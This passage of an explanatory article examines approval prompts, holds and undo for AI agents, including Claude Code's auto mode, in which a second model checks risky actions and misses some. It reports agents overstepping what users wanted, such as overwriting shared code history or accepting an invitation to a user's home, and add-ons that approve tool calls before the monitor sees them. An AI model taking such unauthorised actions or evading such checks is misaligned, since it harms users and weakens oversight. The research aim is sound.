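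Saving a copy of a file before an edit removed only one question from the ordinary runs. The replay also assumed that the user hadn't approved a budget for compensable actions. With a budget, an agent could have taken some of those actions without asking, although nobody has tested how many. A personal agent that mostly files documents and updates a private calendar would make more restorable changes than a customer service agent.

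The rule for severe actions triggered about 43% fewer approval prompts than the rule for every change, but would have stopped only nine of the 29 attack actions. These counts don't measure how users would have answered. The replay also continued unchanged after each prompt, although in practice a refusal could have changed the rest of the task.

At about 1.6 questions per task, someone who gave an agent ten such tasks a day would answer more than 5,700 questions a year. At 30 seconds each, that takes about 48 hours a year. If 3% of the proposals were wrong and the user caught 13.6% of those, they would stop about 23 mistakes and miss about 149. The error rate is invented and the detection rate comes from programming, but the example shows why each prompt has to be worth reading.

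### Leaving the decision to a model

Claude Code now sends most approval requests to a second model. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) dates the change to August 14, 2026, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the new setting, auto mode, as the default. Users can still switch to manual approval.

In the version Anthropic describes in its engineering post, the agent can read files and edit those inside the user's project without a check. Edits are exempt partly because the user can review them in the version history. For riskier actions, the second model compares what the agent is about to do with what the user asked for. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to influence it toward a bad decision.

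Anthropic tested this model on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and the model blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Anthropic then tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it let through about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, when a user asked an agent to clean up a proposed code change, the model took this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. Robb's keyboard sale went wrong similarly, because permission to answer messages covered an invitation to his home. Checking only for danger wouldn't have established whether he had agreed to that invitation.

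When the second model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method. It asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a mistaken block usually leads to a retry instead of a prompt. Anthropic says this is a big improvement for people who had turned off approvals, but arguably worse for anyone who had been checking every action carefully. Add-ons can also weaken the protection. Pipeline Mag reports that since October, Claude Code users have been able to install some that approve a tool call before the second model checks it.

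An agent can also stop on its own. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic found that 11% of these stops were requests for approval, while 35% offered the user a choice between approaches. Asking more often on complex tasks suggests that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but the study didn't measure whether it stopped at the right moments.

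Results are less encouraging in tests that do measure this, such as AgentAbstain. The models that Kovalenko and Redchych trained to ask didn't always ask when using unfamiliar tools. A model can filter out many bad actions, but it isn't yet reliable enough to be the only safeguard for actions like disclosing medical information.

### Checking before or after the action

For an irreversible action, a prompt may be the user's last chance to prevent harm. A user who catches only one bad disclosure in seven still prevents some lasting harm, as long as such prompts are rare enough to be worth reading. Approval also creates a record of consent, which can help settle a payment dispute.

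With a hold or an easy undo, the user doesn't have to approve every action, most of which are correct. Undo also lets the user judge the result instead of a description of it. Somebody who approved an order for the wrong shoes may realise the mistake as soon as they try them on. Seeing the result helps less with email, because a sent message looks the same as its draft and the user may learn nothing new until the recipient replies.

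The evidence against frequent prompts is fairly strong. People approve almost every prompt, they caught few dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and research on security warnings suggests that repetition reduces attention. A few well-placed checks, like those Zhou and colleagues tested, may avoid some of this fatigue. The evidence for holds is weaker. Anthropic's figures on interruptions show that experienced programmers step in while an agent is working, but not how often they act in time. Software such as GoEX and the tests of saved copies show that some actions can be reversed, but they don't measure how often users notice a mistake before the undo window closes.

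A useful next study would give people an agent that makes the same planted mistakes under three conditions: a prompt before each action, a one-hour hold with a notification, and immediate action with an undo button. It would measure how many mistakes people corrected in time and how much attention each method took. It should last several weeks, since a prompt may stop working after the user has seen it a hundred times.
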